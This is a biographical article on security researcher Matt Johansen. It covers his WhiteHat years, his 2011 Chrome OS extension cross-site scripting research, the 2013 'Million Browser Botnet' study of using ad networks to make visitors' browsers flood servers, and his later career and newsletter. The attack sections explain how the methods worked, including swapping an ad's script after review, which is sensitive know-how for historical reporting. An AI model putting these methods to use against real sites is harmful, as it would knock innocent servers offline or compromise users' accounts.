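# Matt Johansen: from WhiteHat Security to the Vulnerable U newsletter

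## Early career at WhiteHat Security and the 2011 Chrome OS research

Matt Johansen is an American computer security practitioner who started out testing websites for flaws at WhiteHat Security, later held senior security posts in finance and at Reddit, and in 2023 founded Vulnerable U, a weekly computer security newsletter with an accompanying video channel. Vulnerable U (2026) claims more than 32,000 readers for the newsletter. Most of the public record of Johansen's early career comes from Johansen, through speaker biographies, an alumni profile and a career profile. The conference talks are better documented because reporters attended them.

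Johansen worked in those years in web application security, which means finding and fixing flaws in websites and the programs that run behind them. Much of it concerns JavaScript, the programming language that websites run inside a visitor's browser. If an online bookshop displays readers' reviews exactly as they were typed, someone can submit JavaScript as a review, and every later visitor's browser will run that code as though the shop had written it. This is called cross-site scripting, or XSS. The planted code can read whatever the visitor sees on the page, and often the session cookie too, a token that the shop's server uses to recognise a logged-in visitor. Anyone with a copy of that cookie can act as the visitor. The damage is normally limited to the bookshop, because browsers stop one site's code from reading another site's pages.

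Browser extensions weaken that last protection. An extension is an add-on program that runs in the browser with permissions its developer requests. For example, the developer of an extension that compares book prices might request access to every website so that it works in every shop. Extensions are made of web pages and JavaScript, so this one can have the same flaw as the bookshop. If it displays book titles without first neutralising any code in them, an attacker can hide JavaScript in a title. That code then runs with the extension's permissions and can reach the user's webmail and bank as well as the bookshop.

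### From Adelphi to the Threat Research Center

Johansen graduated from Adelphi University in New York with a computer science degree in 2008. In a 2014 Adelphi alumni profile, he said he owed his career to Twitter, which he had joined as a junior without seeing the point of it. He asked questions there of people such as the heads of privacy and risk at Verizon and PayPal, and they answered. He then travelled to conferences in Washington and Las Vegas to meet them in person, and consulting work followed. Years later, the podcast host Tom Eston introduced him in Security Boulevard's *Vulnerable U* as one of the original "Security Twits".

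According to Stackforce's first-person career profile, *Matt Johansen*, Johansen spent six months of 2008 as a data security analyst at Arrow Electronics and took short consulting contracts in 2009. From October 2009 to July 2010 he worked for the consultancy VerSprite, where he ran penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) on networks and web applications. In July 2010 he moved from New York to California for an entry-level job at WhiteHat. SecurityWeek reports that Jeremiah Grossman, a former information security officer at Yahoo, founded the company in 2001.

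Johansen rose quickly. The career profile lists him as an application security specialist until June 2011, then a supervisor, and a senior manager from October 2011 to December 2014. It also lists him as director of security services and research from July 2010 to August 2015, but those dates cover his whole employment at the company, so they cannot be the dates of that post. Johansen describes the directorship as his "last stint" there, after he had stopped managing people, which would put it in 2015 or shortly before.

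He worked in the Threat Research Center, the team that tested customers' websites by hand and did research. WhiteHat's main product was Sentinel, a subscription service that scanned customers' websites for vulnerabilities all year round. Automatic scanners raise false alarms and are bad at noticing flaws in a site's rules for what users can do. WhiteHat Security (2010) announced the Center that October and said its engineers tuned the scanner, checked each finding, and wrote custom tests for each business, such as one that checked whether one user could gain another's privileges. When the team learned of a new kind of attack, it would write a test and run it on all customers' sites. In this account, software searched for flaws and engineers judged the results, but the announcement is marketing, and its promise to remove "virtually all" false positives may be exaggerated.

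The operation grew quickly. WhiteHat counted more than 2,700 assessed websites in October 2010. Johansen and Osborn (2011) reported 4,000 sites and more than 400 corporate customers in *Hacking Google ChromeOS*, the slides for a preview of their conference talk. By 2014 Johansen was telling Adelphi University that the company tested 35,000 sites.

The last number also appears in the biography that OWASP AppSec USA printed for its 2014 conference, which credits Johansen with having "oversaw and assessed" more than 35,000 web applications before becoming a manager. But he left hands-on testing in 2011, when WhiteHat had roughly 4,000 sites in all, so the 35,000 must be the company's whole portfolio in 2014. An earlier biography, which InfoconDB lists under the misspelt name *Matt Johanson*, credits him with overseeing more than 250 applications, a believable load for one tester. It also calls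 him a professor at Adelphi and San Jose State University. According to his own career profile, he taught the web security part of one undergraduate class at each, in March and May of 2011.

### Hacking Google Chrome OS

Johansen first drew press attention for his research on Chrome OS, a Google operating system in which almost everything happens inside the Chrome browser and almost nothing is stored on the machine. In late 2010, while still developing the system, Google gave a prototype notebook, the Cr-48, to members of the public who applied to test it. WhiteHat was among the few security companies to get one early. Johansen said at a preview event that Google had supplied it for security testing, as InternetNews' *Whitehat Targets Chrome OS at Black Hat* (2011) reported, while Threatpost's *Black Hat* described an audit that Google had authorised. Johansen and a WhiteHat colleague, Kyle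 Osborn, spent months on the research. They presented the results as "Hacking Google Chrome OS" at Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas, on 3 August 2011, and three days later at its sister event, DEF CON.

Johansen later told Adelphi University that he had been at WhiteHat for less than six months at the time. This account fits the discovery of the bug, around the turn of the year, better than the talk, which came thirteen months after he joined.

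Chrome OS offered very little to a conventional attacker, who wants to get a malicious program onto the hard drive, so the pair looked at where the user's data was kept instead. It was in Google's online services, which the laptop's browser and browser extensions could access. Since users could not install ordinary software, they would have to get any extra function from extensions, many of them written by unknown developers.

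Their main example was ScratchPad, a note-taking extension that Google had written and preinstalled on the notebooks. It synced notes with a folder called "ScratchPad" in the user's Google Docs account. This setup had two weaknesses. Google Docs let anyone share a folder with anyone else without the recipient's consent. ScratchPad would also run JavaScript typed into a document's title, according to zvelo's *Black Hat*, a conference report by an attendee who developed Chrome extensions.

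The attacker wrote a note containing JavaScript, put it in a folder and shared the folder with the victim. The note then appeared in the victim's ScratchPad without the victim asking for it. eWeek's *Google Chrome OS Hacked Using ScratchPad Extension in Black Hat Preview* (2011) described Johansen's demonstration on 14 July, in which the victim only had to open the note. The code ran as part of ScratchPad, which had permission to access Google's sites. Because the victim was already logged in to Google in that browser, the code could fetch their Gmail contacts without a password.

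It could also steal session cookies, which the attacker could use to take over the victim's Google account. Code of this kind could spread as a worm from one ScratchPad user to the next by sharing the poisoned folder with everyone in the victim's contacts, though the zvelo attendee described this as something the flaw made possible, not something the pair ran on stage.

Johansen demonstrated code that ran in the victim's browser and requested data from Google just as the browser itself would. Some early coverage gives a misleading idea of this method. Reuters broke the story at the end of June, and iTnews' *Web extensions to become a new attack vector*, which drew on the Reuters report, described Johansen as intercepting data on its way between the extension and Google's cloud.

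ScratchPad's access to Google's sites was already a serious risk, but the research had wider implications because many other extensions had permission to act on every site. Kaplan (2011), in *Chrome extension hack pwns everyone*, quoted Johansen's summary: "Cross-site scripting on an extension can attack the user of any website." Ordinarily, an attacker who wants to steal a bank login through XSS has to find a flaw in that bank's website. If an extension with access to every site is flawed, the attacker can use it instead. The planted code can stay in the browser until the user visits a bank, PayPal or Facebook, and then insert a key logger into the page.

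The pair demonstrated this by stealing users' credentials for LastPass, an online password manager, through a flaw in a different extension. LastPass itself had no vulnerability, as they said on stage. Chrome's sandboxing did not prevent the attack. It runs each tab in a separate process so that a hostile page cannot interfere with other tabs, but an extension with permission for all sites has legitimate access to every tab, and the attacker's code uses that access.

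The last demonstration dealt with deliberately malicious extensions. Google did not review extensions before they appeared in its Web Store. Osborn uploaded one that he and Johansen had loaded with malicious features, including a scan of the private network behind the user's firewall, and the store accepted it. They took it down immediately, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacking Google Chrome Talk Puts Security Focus on Extensions* (2011). I think this test shows less than the LastPass one, because it only tested how the store screened extensions. Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos pointed out that an attacker would still struggle to persuade large numbers of people to install a malicious extension. He worried instead about popular, legitimate extensions with security flaws.

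### Google's answer and the shrug from developers

Google fixed ScratchPad quickly, according to the researchers, and paid Johansen a $1,000 reward. It did not dispute the findings but objected to treating them as a Chrome OS problem. A spokesman told several reporters that "this conversation is about the web, not Chrome OS", and told Threatpost that calling extensions a new attack surface created by Chrome OS seemed inconsistent.

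This complaint has considerable merit, since XSS was an old problem by 2011 and Chrome extensions also ran on Windows and Mac computers. The zvelo attendee, who found the talk "simultaneously outstanding and shocking", made the same complaint, saying that the title should have had "Extensions" in place of "OS". OStatic's *Chrome OS' Reported Security Problems Are In Fact Web Problems* (2011) argued that most people were still far safer on Chrome OS than on Windows. Johansen and Osborn would probably not have objected, since their preview slides list things Google had done very well, including isolating tabs, storing almost nothing locally and eliminating most modern viruses.

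But the title had some basis. Google had written the vulnerable extension and shipped it with the machine. Extensions were also the main way to add features to a Chromebook, the commercial successor to the Cr-48, whereas a Windows user can do without them.

A disagreement over whether malware could survive a reboot got less attention than it deserved. Caesar Sengupta, the director of Chrome OS, said that a compromised machine was designed to repair itself by rebooting. The abstract of the talk, preserved in InfoconDB's *Hacking Google Chrome OS* (2011), lists JavaScript malware that could survive a reboot among the remaining weaknesses. Both statements can be true, because the reboot check Sengupta described verifies the operating system's code, while a poisoned note is stored in the user's Google account and will still be there afterward.

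The two sides also differed over how much users knew. Johansen said that a mobile app had to ask the user for access, while an extension's developer set its permissions. CRN's *No Big Deal* (2011) replied, in effect, that the Web Store already showed a low, medium or high alert for each extension, depending on how much it could see. That is a fair correction, but a warning label doesn't protect users from a bug in an extension they had good reason to install. Although the press had covered the talk widely, CRN found almost no reaction among Chrome OS developers and bloggers, and offered the labels as a possible reason.

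Extension developers may have heard this advice already. On 22 July 2011, between the preview and the talk, Google engineer Erik Kay published *Writing Extensions More Securely* on the Chromium Blog. He warned that an attacker who exploits an extension may gain all its privileges, and told developers to request as few permissions as they could. He also announced that from version 14 Chrome would let an extension declare a Content Security Policy, a list of the places from which it may load scripts. Under a strict policy, the browser refuses to run code from anywhere else, such as the title of a note. But developers were free to ignore both the policy and the advice. Johansen and Osborn's remedies, better code and narrower permissions, also depended on thousands of outside developers making the effort.

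Within weeks, it became clearer how many of them did not take it. That September, Schneier on Security's *Insecure Chrome Extensions* (2011) drew attention to a review in which 27 of 100 Chrome extensions leaked all their privileges to an attacker on the web or on the same Wi-Fi network. Carlini and Wagner (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, reported 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of the 100 extensions they examined. These findings are much stronger evidence than the handful of examples in the Black Hat talk, and they bear out Johansen's prediction in the preview that vulnerabilities would be "plentiful". Carlini and Wagner also found that Chrome's protections mostly succeeded against attacks from websites. They calculated that banning scripts fetched over an unencrypted connection and scripts written directly into a page would have prevented 47 of the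 50 most severe vulnerabilities. A strict version of Kay's voluntary policy already blocked both.

### Houston, Liquidmatrix and HackerKast

By the time that study appeared, Johansen was running a team in Texas. WhiteHat had raised $8 million from Investor Growth Capital and, according to Digital Media Wire, planned a Threat Research Center in Houston. Realty News Report wrote that the company had leased 7,257 square feet on Woodway, which a WhiteHat executive called its first office outside Silicon Valley. Johansen moved to Houston in 2012 to start the office and described himself to Adelphi University as "employee zero".

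The office's existence is therefore well documented, but its size is less certain. Johansen told the university in 2014 that the company had hired 51 people for Houston in just over two years, about as many as all of WhiteHat had employed when he joined. The figure of more than 65 appears only in the career profile and may well be a later count. However, the profile is not exact on every point. According to it, WhiteHat grew from "a few hundred websites" to tens of thousands after October 2011, but the total in the preview slides was already 4,000 that August. Johansen was perhaps thinking of customers, who numbered about 400.

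As a senior manager, Johansen hired and trained testers and became one of the company's regular public speakers. He returned to Black Hat in 2013 to present an experiment that used online advertisements to run code in strangers' browsers.

In March 2009, before VerSprite and more than a year before he joined WhiteHat, Johansen began writing for Liquidmatrix Security Digest, a site where working security people commented on the news. He also co-hosted its podcast, and according to the career profile he stayed with Liquidmatrix until February 2018. Liquidmatrix described the podcast as five opinionated professionals speaking only for themselves. Episodes covered the week's news and data breaches, followed by brief items that the hosts had a rule against debating. The podcast was meant to be weekly but often wasn't.

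Near the end of his time at WhiteHat, Johansen helped launch HackerKast, the company's weekly video podcast with Grossman, the founder, and Robert Hansen, the vice president of WhiteHat Labs, better known in the field as "RSnake". The career profile lists the podcast among the director's duties, along with sales support and product launches.

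## The 2013 Million Browser Botnet experiment

On 31 July 2013, before HackerKast existed, Johansen and Grossman gave a talk at Black Hat called "Million Browser Botnet". They argued that anyone with a few dollars could buy an online advertisement and use the browsers displaying it to knock a website offline. They had already tried this on their own server.

A botnet is a group of computers that an attacker controls, usually by infecting each one with malware that takes instructions from the attacker's server. Botnets are often used for denial of service, which makes a website unavailable by using up its connections or other resources. Suppose an online bookshop's server can handle 256 requests at once. If an attacker keeps all 256 places occupied, a customer's browser waits and eventually times out. When the requests come from many machines, the attack is called distributed denial of service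 (DDoS), and the shop can't stop it by blocking a single address.

### An attack made of ordinary requests

To build a botnet, an attacker normally has to trick thousands of people into installing something or exploit a flaw in their software. Johansen and Grossman did neither. Web pages routinely include images and scripts from other sites, and browsers fetch them without asking the user. A news page might carry an advertisement whose JavaScript makes the browser fetch an image from a bookshop's site repeatedly for as long as the page is open. The reader sees only a banner. The advertisement's code can't read the bookshop's pages, but each request still takes up a connection on its server.

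This left no malware for an antivirus program to find and no bug for a browser maker to patch. It also made the attacker's control brief, because the code runs only in the open page and stops when the reader closes the tab or the advertising network puts a different banner in the slot. Johansen counted this as an advantage because it left no traces. Despite the talk's title, he said, "It's not a botnet because it's not persistent," according to Threatpost's *Buy An Ad, Own a Browser Botnet* (2013). Boing Boing (2013) noted that the pair also admitted an attacker could do less with browsers than with infected computers.

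The basic idea was older than the talk. In *Cashing out the Great Cannon?* (2015), Pellegrino, Rossow and colleagues trace it to a 2006 paper on "puppetnets" and a 2010 Black Hat talk by Lavakumar Kuppan. But nobody had found a convenient way to reach enough browsers at once. In his abstract for *Million Browser Botnet* (2013), Grossman lists earlier attempts, including poisoned search results and links spammed over Facebook and Twitter, and complains that they lacked scale. Advertising networks sell that scale, so the new part of the research was using them for distribution.

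### The test on a rented server

At the time, most of the nearly two dozen major advertising networks did not let advertisers include code. Hundreds of smaller ones asked fewer questions, according to Innovation Toronto's *Online Ads Could Create ‘Million Browser Botnet’*. WhiteHat submitted its advertisement, a dull banner promising a free 30-day trial, to several networks. Johansen told eWeek that reviewers cared whether the image fitted and a click led to a page that existed, and that the networks that accepted JavaScript did not analyse his.

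A closer look might not have helped. *How to create a massive DDoS botnet using cheap online ads* explained that the banner loaded its script from a server the researchers controlled, so they could change the script after the network had approved the advertisement.

They targeted a single machine, rented in Amazon's cloud, that ran Apache, a widely used web server program. In one day the network displayed the banner more than 8,000 times, and 15 people clicked on it. Within 18 hours the campaign had generated 8.1 million requests, enough to take the server down. eWeek reported 20 million hits in total, presumably from a later count. Each hit was a request, and each browser sent requests as fast as it could, so the hits came from far fewer than 20 million people. If the 8,000 displays and the 8.1 million requests are from the same day, each display produced about a thousand requests.

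To stay stable, browsers open only six to eight connections to a site at a time and make further requests wait, which also limited what the botnet could do. On stage, the pair ran a script that tried to open 300 connections, but only six opened. They then switched from HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, to FTP, a protocol for transferring files. Firefox did not apply the limit to FTP, and all 300 connections went through. Grossman said they had left this trick out of the advertising campaign because the people whose browsers they were using did not know about it, though those people had not agreed to the slower HTTP version either.

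The most quoted figures, 256 simultaneous connections and about 1.5 million connections an hour, seem to come from the stage demonstration. Threatpost attributed them to the loop running against the server during the talk, so they may not measure connections from strangers' browsers. Apache's default settings allowed 256 requests at once, which suggests that the server was full. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demonstrate ‘Million Browser Botnet’ Concept Built on Legitimate Ad Networks* (2013) also described an attack that tied up connections without needing a great volume of data. At six connections per browser, 43 browsers could fill such a server, so the attack did not need a million browsers, nor were that many used.

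### The price of a million browsers

The researchers extrapolated the million in the title from a smaller test. They paid $0.50 and 1,000 machines contacted their server, so a million would cost $500. *How to create a massive DDoS botnet using cheap online ads* instead quotes Grossman as putting the cost at about $150. Price differences between ad networks may fully explain the gap.

Grossman also said that an attacker could bring down an unprotected Apache server for under $10. The test supports this well, since 8,000 displays at the quoted price come to $4. His guess that taking down a site with good DDoS protection "probably wouldn't cost $100" has much less support, and he said he didn't know. The pair later repeated the talk at the SecTor and AppSec California conferences. According to the abstract in OWASP's *Million Browser Botnet* (2014), they had since tested the attack against Akamai,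 which shields websites from such floods, but the abstract gives no result.

A bigger problem with the $500 figure is that the million ad displays it buys are spread over however long the ad network takes to show them, but a botnet's strength depends on how many machines are running at once.

Pellegrino and colleagues tried to measure the cost of such a botnet properly. In May 2015 they placed four harmless advertisements with Google's display network, each of which contacted a server that recorded the visits. Google approved them in 30 to 40 minutes. It also approved copies that led to a page whose content was invisible, so the researchers inferred that no human was checking. Over a week the advertisements produced 32,932 requests and cost about $1.23, because Google charged only for clicks.

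One of the four contacted the server every five seconds, which showed how long each person kept the page open. The researchers used this to estimate that running one browser for one day cost about $0.02. They put the cost of a computer infected with malware at between $0.0006 and $0.014. They called the costs comparable, though their browser figure is higher than the top of the malware range. The browser figure is also very rough, because it is based on four cents of spending and an advertisement that never reached more than 69 addresses in a day.

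Their other objections don't depend on the price. An attacker can order a conventional botnet to start at once, but can't control exactly when an advertising network starts a campaign or predict how many people it will reach. One of the four advertisements reached 774 addresses on its best day and 40 on its worst. Scripts in a browser also can't fake the sender's internet address, and the browser normally labels their requests with the site they came from, which gives the victim a way to filter them. However, a single browser could send more requests than the six-connection limit suggests. On a fast local network, Firefox sent up to about 2,900 a second, because each connection finished quickly and made room for the next.

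Brannon Dorsey, an artist and programmer in Chicago, ran a much closer repeat of the 2013 test and published it in early 2018. He bought a banner from PopUnder, a Russian advertising network, and changed what it loaded after the review, as Johansen and Grossman could. Boing Boing reported that his code ran in 117,852 browsers at 30,234 internet addresses within about three hours, for about $15. That works out at $127 per million browsers or $496 per million addresses, close to the two prices reported in 2013.

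Dorsey's data also show that this was far from a million browsers at once. He recorded 327 days of browser time. Even if all of it fell within those three hours, that would average about 2,600 browsers at any moment. (The 15-minute average stay in the press reports must be per address, since the average per browser was only four minutes.) In a separate test, visitors' browsers did calculations of the kind used in password cracking. Malware News' *The Coming Battle for Your Web Browser* reported that 324 were connected at one point. Together they were still about a hundred times faster than his home workstation. He also tried a denial-of-service attack on his own website, and it worked "pretty well".

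Dorsey paid about 4.6 cents for each day of browser time, more than double the 2015 estimate. Keeping a million browsers running for a day would therefore cost about $20,000 at the 2015 price and $46,000 at his, if a network could supply them. Ty Miller, the founder of the security company Threat Intelligence, told iTnews in 2013 that a conventional botnet cost about $350 a day. The advertising method therefore seems to be good value for taking a small server offline for an hour, but too expensive for a sustained attack.

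### Real attacks through strangers' browsers

In March 2015 someone used the browsers of unwitting website visitors to launch a very large attack on GreatFire.org, a group that helps people get around Chinese censorship, and then on two pages the group ran on the software-hosting site GitHub. Citizen Lab's *China's Great Cannon* (2015) found that a system on the links between China and the rest of the internet was intercepting requests to servers of the Chinese search company Baidu, from which many websites load Baidu's advertising or visitor-counting scripts. The system let about 98% of the requests through and answered the rest with a malicious script that made the visitor's browser attack GreatFire or GitHub.

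Citizen Lab named this system the Great Cannon and saw "compelling evidence" that the Chinese government ran it. In a sample of GreatFire's logs, 16.6 million requests came from only 13,183 addresses, two-thirds of them in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The attack confirms Johansen and Grossman's claim that ordinary browsers can do serious damage without being infected. It does little to support their claim about advertising, because the attacker didn't buy ads but hijacked advertising scripts, which were convenient traffic for someone who already controlled the network.

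That September, Cloudflare's *Mobile Ad Networks as DDoS Vectors* described a better match, a flood against a Cloudflare customer that peaked at 275,000 requests a second and totaled 4.5 billion in a day, from 650,000 addresses. Nearly all the addresses were in China, and most belonged to phones and tablets. The requests came from real browsers that had opened pages containing many advertisements and a malicious script. Marek Majkowski, who investigated the attack, thought an advertising network was the most plausible way so many phones had reached those pages, but called this speculation. He credited Grossman and Johansen with suggesting this route, and agreed with them that distributing the script was harder than writing it. If he was right about the network, this attack came closest to the one in their title, although, again, the addresses were counted over a day and may not all have been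 active at once. Cloudflare said it absorbed the flood automatically.

### Whose problem is it?

Grossman said at Black Hat that he did not know who was responsible. Browser makers could not stop pages from contacting other sites without breaking the web, and advertising networks could not ban code without hurting their business. The people whose browsers took part would not notice any harm.

Others mostly agreed about the incentives. Rothman (2013), in *Yet Another Reason To Hate Online Ads*, thought the ad networks should have better controls and noted that the sites showing the banners had left the matter entirely to the networks. He suggested that companies could watch for bursts of traffic leaving their offices, but predicted that most would not bother: "These folks have no incentive to deal with this issue, so they won't." Miller worried about extortion. iTnews added that investigators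 might be able to trace an attacker only through the payment for the advertisement. Rothman, however, expected attackers to use stolen credit cards, and Dorsey later paid in bitcoin.

Johansen was a little more hopeful than Grossman. He told eWeek that WhiteHat was already talking to Google and Mozilla, and he recommended two browser extensions to users. NoScript blocks scripts until the user allows them, and Request Policy asks before a page contacts another site. On stage he conceded that few people would put up with NoScript to protect strangers. Grossman added that NoScript wouldn't stop the denial-of-service attack anyway, because an advertisement could make the requests with plain HTML and no script. Request Policy might stop those requests, but users would still have to want to install it.

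Ad blockers avoid the incentive problem because people install them for their own benefit. Grossman thought they might become a security tool if the technique caught on, and Dorsey's first recommendation in 2018 was to use one. Neither man could offer much to the owner of a small website under attack, who cannot control what other people install.

### Would it work today?

The FTP trick from the 2013 talk would not work today. Schuster and Kerschbaumer (2018), in *Blocking FTP subresource loads within non-FTP documents in Firefox 61*, announced that Firefox would no longer load FTP content inside ordinary web pages. Mozilla's *Stopping FTP support in Firefox 90* (2021) reported the removal of FTP from the browser altogether and said that other major browsers had made the same decision. Mozilla's stated reason both times was that FTP sends data unencrypted, so attackers can read it or tamper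 with it, and the loophole seems to have closed as a side effect.

Google's Chrome has also limited advertisements since version 85, released in 2020. It removes any advertisement that uses more than 4 megabytes of network data or keeps the browser's main processing thread busy for more than 15 seconds in any half-minute or 60 seconds in total. Chrome for Developers' *Understand Chrome's Heavy Ad Interventions* (2025) warns that many repeated requests can add up to the network limit, and Johansen and Grossman's method consisted entirely of repeated requests. Neither their campaign nor Dorsey's was subject to these limits.

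But Google was trying to save users' batteries and data allowances, and Delaney (2020) said in *Intent to Ship* that the measure targeted only the heaviest 0.3% of advertisements. Chrome recognises advertisements by comparing what they load with a list of known sources, and the limits no longer apply to an advertisement once the user has clicked on it. The limits also apply to each advertisement separately, so a campaign shown often enough could still generate a great many requests. An attacker who found a careless advertising network could probably still cause trouble for a small, unprotected server this way, though each browser would send fewer requests than in 2013.

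Browsers will still send the requests. In January 2026 the operator of archive.today, a site that stores copies of web pages, began using visitors' browsers to attack a blog that had investigated who ran the site. According to the blogger's own account, Gyrovague's *archive.yesterday* (2026), the page where visitors prove they are human made their browsers contact the blog about three times a second. The operator already had an audience, so the attack did not involve an advertising network. Wikipedia alone had nearly 700,000 links to the site.

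Ad blockers stopped the requests once a volunteer-run blocklist had added the blog's address, but the attack continued until June. It did little harm. The blog's owner paid WordPress.com a flat fee, so the extra traffic cost nothing, and news of the attack brought the blog more than 40,000 readers. Wikipedia's editors were already debating whether to keep sending readers to a page that ran malicious code in their browsers. Mitchsavl (2026) reported in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* that the editors then found that someone had altered archived pages to insert the blogger's name, and that in February they decided to remove the links.

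## From corporate security to a newsletter business

Johansen left WhiteHat in August 2015, two years after the botnet talk, to become head of security at Honest Dollar, a financial technology start-up in Austin, Texas. After finding flaws for other companies to fix at WhiteHat, he now had to build a security programme from nothing and take responsibility for it. According to Stackforce, he was acting chief information security officer (CISO), the person responsible for a company's overall security. He wrote the policies and added security checks to the company's software development. When Goldman Sachs examined the company before buying it, he had to show that its security was sound.

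After the sale he became a vice president at Goldman in May 2016, a middle rank there. He says he was one of three CISOs for its consumer businesses. In 2025 he told Growth In Reverse, a podcast about running newsletters, that the sale had "forced" him into a big bank. He chose to stay in banking a year later, when friends recruited him to Bank of America.

### Finding and fixing at Bank of America

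Johansen joined the bank in May 2017 as a cloud security architect. The bank ran some of its software on computers rented from outside providers, and some in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. He had to make the bank's existing security controls work in both. That can be awkward because a rule such as "scan every server once a week" will miss a container that exists for ten minutes.

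In March 2018 he became a senior security manager with a large team, and his duties came to include the bank's vulnerability management programme. Organisations use these programmes to find known weaknesses in their machines and get them fixed. The work starts with a list of what the organisation owns, because staff can't scan a machine they don't know about. Scanners then compare the software and settings on each machine with databases of published flaws.

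If a scan of two million devices finds a serious flaw on one in a hundred, the team has 20,000 repairs to arrange. Most are on machines that belong to other departments, and some of those can't go offline during banking hours. The team therefore ranks the repairs, putting a public web server that criminals are already attacking ahead of a test machine with no outside connection. It gives each owner a deadline and scans again later to check whether the repair worked.

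According to the career profile, Johansen's team continuously scanned "millions of endpoints" (devices on the bank's network) and thousands of web applications. The team also agreed repair deadlines with the systems' owners, checked that machines kept to the bank's standard settings, and examined what the bank exposed to the internet. The figures are Johansen's own, but the biography in SC Media's *Finding Strength in Weakness* lists the same two jobs in the same order, first cloud and container security, then all work to find and fix vulnerabilities.

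The banks also restricted what Johansen could say in public. He told Growth In Reverse that big banks tell new employees in their first week that they can no longer talk about the job on social media or on stage: "You're never allowed to do that again." He said he disappeared from the internet for five or six years as a result, apart from posts about things like breakfast tacos.

The dates mostly fit this story, since he worked for the two banks for about five and a half years. But the career profile lists him as a co-host of the Liquidmatrix podcast until February 2018, nearly two years after he joined Goldman. Perhaps the podcast had petered out by then and he never updated the end date.

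### A smaller team at Reddit

Johansen joined Reddit in December 2021 as principal security architect. In October 2023 he became head of software security, leading the team responsible for securing the software Reddit wrote. He left in November 2024.

Several sources support this sequence. SC Media introduced him as principal security architect when he appeared on its podcast to talk about the new newsletter. *Reddit's Matt Johansen on renouncing superhero culture and what comes next* (Kinsella, 2024) gave the later title that April, as did the security podcast Decipher after the Black Hat conference in August. By August 2025, Farnum and Van Ryder introduced him only as the founder of Vulnerable U in *Get in Loser, We're Going to ShmooCon with Matt Johansen*. Guests usually supply their own biographies, so these sources show that Johansen's account has been consistent more than they independently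 confirm the jobs. Still, he used the Reddit titles in public while he worked there, when colleagues could easily have objected.

Vulnerable U's website, *Security expertise, delivered differently*, describes Johansen as "Director of Security at major tech companies" before he started the business, a title that appears in none of the other biographies. The closest is his directorship at WhiteHat, a security vendor. He did build a security programme from the ground up, as the website also claims, but at Honest Dollar, a start-up. The wording looks like marketing shorthand for "head of" and "senior manager", and those more specific titles are more reliable. He also started Vulnerable U while still working at Reddit.

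Thomas Kinsella interviewed Johansen for The Future of Security Operations, a podcast sponsored by the automation company Tines. They talked about moving from Bank of America's large security team to Reddit's small one, and about doing more with fewer resources. They also discussed the sunk-cost fallacy, the habit of sticking with something because of what it has already cost. A security team might, for instance, keep running a scanner because the company has paid for three years of it, even though nobody reads its reports. On a small team, nobody else can make up the hours spent running it.

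Johansen and Kinsella also discussed what should follow "shift left", the industry's slogan for looking for flaws early in development instead of just before release. In practice, this often gives developers more warnings to deal with. They talked about "paved paths" and guardrails, where the security team provides a ready-made way to build software with the protections already in it. For example, an online bookshop could give its developers a page template that neutralises any code in a reader's review, so that nobody has to remember to do it.

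Johansen described his team's work at Reddit in similar terms, as making development "secure by default". An employer can put its own developers on the paved path, but Google could not easily do this with the outside developers who wrote Chrome extensions.

Johansen still had to set priorities when working with small teams. His 2024 conversation with Decipher also covered how hard it is to set security priorities in a large company.

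### Burnout and the case for admitting weakness

Unlike the banks, Reddit let employees talk in public. Johansen told Growth In Reverse that he had wanted to restart his old blog, but noticed that newsletters were "having a moment" and started one instead. Vulnerable U began in March 2023.

The name Vulnerable U is a pun on two meanings of vulnerability. Brené Brown, a popular American speaker, calls herself a vulnerability researcher and talks about the strength people find in admitting weakness. Johansen had spent his career researching security vulnerabilities and had joked about the overlap for years.

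Vulnerable U's welcome note, *Find Strength in Weakness*, argues that security workers feel pressure to look infallible, so they hide mistakes and avoid admitting what they don't know. If they were more open, they could learn from one another and would build stronger defences. Johansen also promised to write about shame, which he thought held people back.

He offered no evidence for this, but it is plausible. An employee who types a password into a fake login page and reports it within minutes gives the security team time to change it, while one who expects a scolding may say nothing for a week. An administrator who forgot to put a server on the scanning list may keep quiet for the same reason. The argument is about candour among colleagues, though, and doesn't imply that companies should publish every flaw before fixing it.

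Johansen's remarks on burnout start with how employers judge defensive work. He told Growth In Reverse that it is a thankless job, in which people are "pretty much invisible until something goes wrong" and then get the blame. He and Kinsella discussed giving up "superhero culture", in which a company depends on a few people to drop everything and rescue it in each emergency. He had already written a guide to handling security incidents with "Don't Rely on Superheroes" in its title. The interview also covered automating parts of incident work and protecting the work-life balance of his teams at Reddit. Automation was a convenient subject for a podcast that Tines paid for, but it does address the problem, since a script can take over some of the repetitive steps that an engineer would otherwise have to wake up to do.

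Johansen also applied security methods to mental health. In the essay *threat model depression*, he tried approaching depression through threat modelling, which security teams use to work out what could go wrong with a system and what they could do about it. He joked that he hoped not to "set the mental health field back a decade". In an early 2024 issue of the newsletter, he argued for reducing stress at its source and not only managing it afterward, which is roughly how he would have dealt with a recurring software flaw.

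The first issues of Vulnerable U gave roughly equal room to an essay, often about mental health, and to headlines with Johansen's comments. When he polled subscribers, about 70% said they came for the news, so the newsletter shifted toward news.

### From side project to company

After Johansen had published two issues, a friend called to say that he had left his security job at Robinhood, the share-trading app, to write his own newsletter full time. Johansen's reaction was "You can get paid for this?" He said the call made him take the project seriously, and that he had not missed a week since. The issue numbers support his claim, since Vulnerable U's *#052* appeared in late February 2024 and number 158 on 6 March 2026, which is 106 issues in 106 weeks.

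He began selling sponsorships at about 12,000 subscribers, through a salesman who worked on commission and already represented two security newsletters with more than 100,000 subscribers each. The salesman offered Vulnerable U to companies that could not afford those two or found them sold out. Johansen was fine with this because he still had a salary. Issue 52, published nine months before he left Reddit, carried an advertisement for a webinar by the security company Prelude. According to Vulnerable U's *#063*, more than 150 people came to the newsletter's party during the RSA security conference in May 2024.

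When Johansen spoke to Growth In Reverse in 2025, about half his income came from sponsorships and half from marketing work for security companies. The sponsors pay more per reader than ordinary advertisers would because a single sale can be worth so much. A customer of Palo Alto Networks, one of his biggest sponsors, may spend millions of dollars a year. His most expensive slot was a sponsored Instagram video, and he said some sponsors had closed deals because of these videos.

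The platforms themselves paid little. Instagram paid nothing for views, and TikTok brought in about $2,000 in his best month and dozens or hundreds of dollars in more ordinary months.

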